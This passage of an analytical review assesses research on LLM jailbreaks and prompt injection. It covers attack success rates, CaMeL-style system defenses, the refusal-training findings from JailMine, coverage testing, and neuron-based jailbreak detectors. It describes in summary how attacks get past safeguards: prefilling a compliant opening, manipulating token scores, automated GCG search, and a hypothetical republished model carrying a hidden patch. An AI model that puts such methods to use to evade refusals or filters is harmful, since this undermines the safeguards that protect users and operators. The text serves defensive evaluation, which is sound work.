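Dziemian and colleagues caution that their contest was easier for attackers than real life, because participants saw the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But participants had only one turn to influence the agent, so the results do not cover attacks that develop over several exchanges.

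Newer models do considerably better. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, then continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query on an internal test.

A test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest, found weaker resistance to attacks than OpenAI's internal test did. Using 1,810 selected attacks from its contests, Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repetition explains only part of the gap between the two tests. At the internal test's failure rate of 0.21%, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder to resist than OpenAI's.

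Anthropic reports similar progress. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. The two companies may have used different sets of Gray Swan attacks, so these figures do not show that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra.

A low attack success rate in one application is a poor guide to the rate in another, as results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, show. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, describes a public challenge to make an email assistant built on that model reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. But in one of Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6, the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 57.1% even with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The email assistant had explicit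 rules against revealing secrets, and its attackers may have been less skilled.

Two reports from the second half of 2026 also qualify the good results. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July, four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, in four different ways within ten days. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of variations on a few, so its size is a poor measure of how well it prepares a model for new ones.

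### Can system design limit the damage?

Companies increasingly assume that some attacks will succeed and try to limit the consequences. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker whom callers will sometimes deceive, so the employer trains the worker but also caps the refunds they can give. In ChatGPT, a safeguard called Safe Url checks whether the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. If so, it asks the user for permission or blocks the transfer. OpenAI adds that filters for malicious input usually miss well-developed attacks, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie.

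CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, takes this idea further. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on CaMeL, describes how it works. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads untrusted content, such as web pages, and extracts the information the plan needs, but it cannot send instructions back to the first model. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of information with its source and who may read it. Before every action, the software checks those labels against a security policy.

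Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to an address listed in a document, and an attacker has changed the address. The attacker cannot add a new step to the plan, but the second model may still extract the wrong address. Because the software records that the address came from an untrusted document, a suitable policy would block the email. The policy has to be strict enough to keep the report from the attacker but still let the agent do legitimate work.

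CaMeL works without retraining the model, so it suits companies that rent access to one. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies a weakness in CaMeL's use of a restricted form of the programming language Python. Some of Python's features make programs hard to check in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information will go.

Researchers have since extended the approach to groups of agents that pass work to one another. James Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on their version in one benchmark, according to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark*. On another benchmark, the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with separate safeguards on each agent.

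CaMeL protects users from hostile content, but it treats the user's own request as trustworthy. It would therefore do little by itself against HouYi, where the attacker is the user, or Pandora, where the attacker writes the application's instructions. Against attacks like HouYi, developers still depend largely on models trained to put the developer's instructions above the user's. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of such attacks in an internal test. Applications that run on older or cheaper models may not have the same protection.

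## What defenses do the authors recommend, and how well founded is the advice?

The authors recommend stronger refusal training, checks on input and output, and automated testing. Most of this is sensible, and companies have since adopted some of it, but none of the five studies built a defense and measured how well it worked. The best-supported finding is that refusal training makes harmful answers less likely but leaves the model able to produce them.

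### What does each study recommend?

| Study | Advice | Related evidence in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Retrain the model on jailbreaks, detect them in the input, monitor the output | No test of any of the three |
| MasterKey | Strengthen refusal training, sanitize input, moderate by context, automate stress tests | Apparent gaps in the filters of Bard and Bing Chat |
| HouYi | Develop better defenses against prompt injection | Attacks that got past six existing defenses |
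| Pandora | Left to future work | None |
| JailMine | Develop more robust training and look for weaknesses early | Tests of existing defenses |

Liu and colleagues make the boldest claim in their taxonomy paper, writing that retraining a model to learn how jailbreak prompts lead to prohibited results "can eliminate jailbreaks". They did not retrain a model, and their introduction gives a reason to doubt the claim. It argues that OpenAI's new rules could not end jailbreaking because people can express the same request in many ways. Retraining may generalize better than rules do, but Liu and colleagues also expect that there are kinds of jailbreak they have not seen, and a model cannot train on those.

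The paper also suggests matching the strength of each safeguard to the seriousness of the offense in US law. The authors say they are not legal experts, and they wrongly cite section 230 of the Communications Decency Act as a law against harmful content. It mainly protects websites from liability for what their users post.

MasterKey's advice takes up one paragraph. Deng and colleagues inferred that Bard and Bing Chat did not check input and relied partly on keywords to check output, so they recommend input sanitization and moderation that considers context. The inference is uncertain, but the advice does not depend on it, because a filter that only looks for listed words will miss harmful text that avoids them. Anthropic's later classifiers, which assess the question and answer together, support the advice on context.

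MasterKey's advice on refusal training has less support. The study attacked complete services, so its results do not show whether the model's training or the filters around it failed.

The case for automated stress testing is stronger, since MasterKey is an automated stress test and found weaknesses that known prompts had missed. Its results also suggest that blocking the most effective prompts would not have been enough on OpenAI's chatbots, where those prompts accounted for 38.2% of successful jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and 42.3% on GPT-4. Blocking them might have helped more on Bard and Bing Chat. Only 11.2% and 12.5% of the top prompts succeeded there, and the researchers suggest that a handful of very effective ones drove the success rate. They do not state how many prompts they count as most effective.

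### Does refusal training remove harmful answers?

Before building JailMine, Li and colleagues examined how five open-weight models refuse. They sent each model 100 harmful requests, ten times each, and on average 6.4% of the responses were harmful. The share rose to 31.4% when the model's input already included the opening of a compliant answer. The refusals were also formulaic, and the researchers could sort 99.2% of them into four types by their first ten tokens. The most common type was a statement that the model is unable to help.

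This suggests that refusal training mainly affects how an answer begins. A model continues from the text it already has, so a refusal becomes less likely after a compliant opening. Qi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about safety training in general in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), and propose training models to return to a refusal even after they have begun a harmful answer.

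JailMine, which alters the models' word scores, succeeded on 95.65% of requests on average, ranging from 90.00% on Gemma 7B to 98.07% on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Without any manipulation, the models complied with 4.92% of requests. Li and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses harmful content rather than eliminating it.

The results support that conclusion, but the judges did not check whether the answers were correct. JailMine therefore shows that refusals are easy to remove but gives little evidence about how much dangerous knowledge the models have.

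The researchers then tested JailMine against three defenses.

| Defense | How it works | JailMine's average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.65% |
| Enhanced safety fine-tuning | Gives the model further safety training | 77.39% |
| SmoothLLM | Randomly alters copies of the prompt and combines the results | 73.05% |
| Prompt adversarial tuning | Adds protective text to the prompt | 67.23% |

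Enhanced safety fine-tuning is the only test of the advice to strengthen refusal training, and its effect varied widely between models. JailMine's success rate fell from 95.93% to 63.08% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 90.00% to 86.92% on Gemma 7B. The extra training helped but did not come close to stopping the attack on any of the five models.

SmoothLLM and prompt adversarial tuning were designed for hostile prompts, whereas JailMine leaves the user's request unchanged. Their failure to stop JailMine is therefore weak evidence of how well they work against ordinary jailbreaks. The same is true of a fourth defense, which rejects prompts that read unnaturally. For that defense, the researchers only measured how natural the text was and inferred that a filter would perform poorly.

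The finding is limited mainly because the attacker must control how the model runs, which users of a closed chatbot cannot do. People who download an open-weight model can, but JailMine only gives them a quick way to get answers they could already get by retraining the model to stop refusing or choosing one that never learned to refuse. Liu and colleagues found nothing in place to block misuse when they tried their prohibited questions on two sizes of Meta's original LLaMA.

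Li and colleagues also describe a threat to people other than the attacker. Someone could add a hidden patch to an open-weight model and republish it as an improved version, which developers would then build into products. Because the patch would change how the model runs, not its parameters, the attack would work only if developers also ran the attacker's code. The paper does not test this scenario.

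Strategic Deflection, a 2025 defense against attacks like JailMine, trains the model to respond to a harmful request with a harmless answer on a related subject. An attacker who prevents a refusal may still get nothing useful. But this behavior also comes from training, so anyone who has the parameters can try to train it away.

Stronger refusal training is therefore reasonable advice for a company that runs its own chatbot and can add filters around the model, but much weaker advice for one that publishes its model's parameters, because the people it most needs to stop can undo the training.

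### What can software testing add?

When software fails, engineers find, reproduce, report and fix the fault, then keep the test and rerun it after later changes in case the fault returns. Wang and co-authors applied the first part of this process to safeguards. MasterKey's team, for example, reported its successful attacks to the companies and said it was working with them on defenses, but the published studies do not include retests.

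Wang's other projects listed by dblp include Drowzee, which tests for factual errors in models' answers, and MeTMaP, which tests for false matches in retrieval-augmented generation. Both use metamorphic testing, which checks whether the answers to related inputs are consistent. This is useful when there is no list of correct answers.

The comparison with software is limited because a jailbreak cannot be traced to particular lines of code and corrected there, as a software fault often can. The company has to retrain the model or add a filter, and it cannot be sure that the fix will also block a reworded version of the jailbreak.

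Testers also need to know when they have tested enough. For ordinary programs, one guide is coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. Researchers have adapted coverage to neural networks by counting how many neurons (the network's small computing units) activate during the tests.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested whether such measures work for language models. The paper, which has Wang as one of its two corresponding authors, appeared at the software-engineering conference ICSE in 2025. The researchers started with 1,500 ordinary queries and added 500 others. A good measure should rise little if the additions paraphrase earlier queries, and more if they are jailbreaks. Neuron coverage did this. It rose by an average of 3.2% with paraphrases and 15.2% with jailbreaks in the parts of the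 models that relate words to one another.

The researchers also tried using coverage to discard redundant tests and to guide the search for new jailbreaks. On Llama 2 7B, a coverage threshold correctly discarded 83.4% of the paraphrases and kept 97.8% of the jailbreaks. Starting from the same five prompts, a search guided by coverage reached 32 successful jailbreaks in the fifth round, compared with 12 for a random search. The search experiment was preliminary and used only one model, but it suggests that coverage can help a developer find weaknesses faster.

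Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RACA* that coverage criteria for small networks do not transfer directly to large language models, because of the models' size and the different aims of testing. The earlier study partly supports this view. It ruled out eight existing criteria as too slow or too complex for large models, and found only two of the five it tested relatively effective on all its models.

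Even a good coverage measure would not show that a model is safe. In ordinary software, a test can run a faulty line of code without revealing the fault. Coverage is even weaker evidence in a language model, because an active neuron does not correspond to a known function that the tester can mark as tested.

### Can a detector recognize jailbreaks from inside the model?

Wang's later work includes defenses, since the coverage study also produced a jailbreak detector. The detector is a small classifier that counts the active neurons in each layer after the model processes the prompt, so it can flag a jailbreak attempt before the model answers.

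Zhou and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on 2,500 ordinary queries and 2,500 jailbreaks. Its accuracy averaged 93.61% across three models and six sets of queries. It detected between 93.5% and 99% of prompts generated with MasterKey, while a filter for unnatural text detected none of them.

*Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* describes a second detector, AbnorDetector. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) first identify the layers in which ordinary queries and jailbreaks differ most. A light version of the detector counts active neurons in those layers, and a full version uses the neurons' actual values. The researchers report an average accuracy of 97.43% for jailbreaks on four open-weight models, compared with 65.8% for GradSafe, an existing method. But the comparison favors AbnorDetector because it was trained on examples of every type of attack in this test and GradSafe was not.

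The fairer test uses two collections of jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

| Version of AbnorDetector | MasterKey prompts recognized | WildJailbreak prompts recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 91.5% to 100% | 71% to 96.5% |
| Full | 99.5% to 100% | 91% to 100% |

These are good results for a defense that adds little processing time. In its lower-overhead setting, AbnorDetector added about 5% to 6% for the smaller models and less than 1.5% for Llama 3.1 70B.

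False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using such detectors. The first detector wrongly flagged 8.6% of the harmless questions in one collection on Llama 2 7B and 17.9% on Pythia 12B. The full version of AbnorDetector wrongly flagged at most 1.7% of ordinary queries in its main setting. But even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a popular service. If one message in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches every attack, it would flag 100 attacks and about 1,000 harmless messages out of every 100,000 messages. Anthropic's latest system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

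It is also unclear what the detectors have learned to recognize. The harmless queries were mostly plain questions and instructions, while many of the jailbreaks were elaborate templates. The coverage study found similar differences in neuron activity in models without safety training, and its authors suggest that unusual templates may partly explain this. A detector that responds to the template could flag a harmless role-play and miss a harmful request in plain language. Neither paper reports a test on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

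The two detectors would also not help much against JailMine, because both examine the model's state at the end of the prompt, before JailMine has changed anything. Anyone who controls how the model runs can also switch the detector off. Like stronger refusal training, the detectors are mainly useful to companies that host their own models.

### Would these defenses survive an attacker who adapts?

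Neither detector has been tested against an attacker trying to evade it. The MasterKey prompts used in the tests were written in 2023 to beat chatbots, before the detectors existed. Zhou and colleagues argue, plausibly, that evasion would be difficult because the attacker would have to make the model's internal state look normal and still get a harmful answer, but they did not try it.

AbnorDetector was tested less rigorously than Wang's attack studies tested other people's defenses. HouYi revised its attacks when they failed, and MasterKey learned from its successful attacks on real chatbots. A comparable test of AbnorDetector would reward an attacker for prompts that get past both the detector and the model's refusal training.

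Security researchers increasingly demand such tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that stronger, adaptive attacks bypass defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The title refers to the attacker's advantage of being able to study a defense and look for a way around it after the defender has committed to a design.

Other research supplies some of what software testing lacks, including an explanation of why jailbreaks work. *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, gives two reasons: a model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its safety training, and its abilities can extend to kinds of input that the safety training did not cover. This explanation helps testers predict where to look for new jailbreaks, whereas the taxonomy's ten patterns describe only jailbreaks that people had already found.

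Another is automated search, such as GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. GCG uses a model's internal calculations to search for text that makes it comply. It needs no examples written by people, so it can find attacks that nobody would think of. In Li and colleagues' comparison, GCG's success rate averaged 68.8% across the five models, ranging from 35% to 98%. A defense that stops prompts written by people may therefore still fail against automated search, and an attack's success rate on one model is a poor guide to its success on another.

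The early studies lacked the common requests and scoring methods that benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench provide. These benchmarks make results easier to compare, but a fixed list of requests becomes a weaker test once developers have trained against it. Wei and colleagues criticize current safety testing for relying on such lists.

A perfect score on a fixed test is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. But at a rate of 0.3%, an attacker making another 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The 0.3% limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test, and an attacker can use a different kind.
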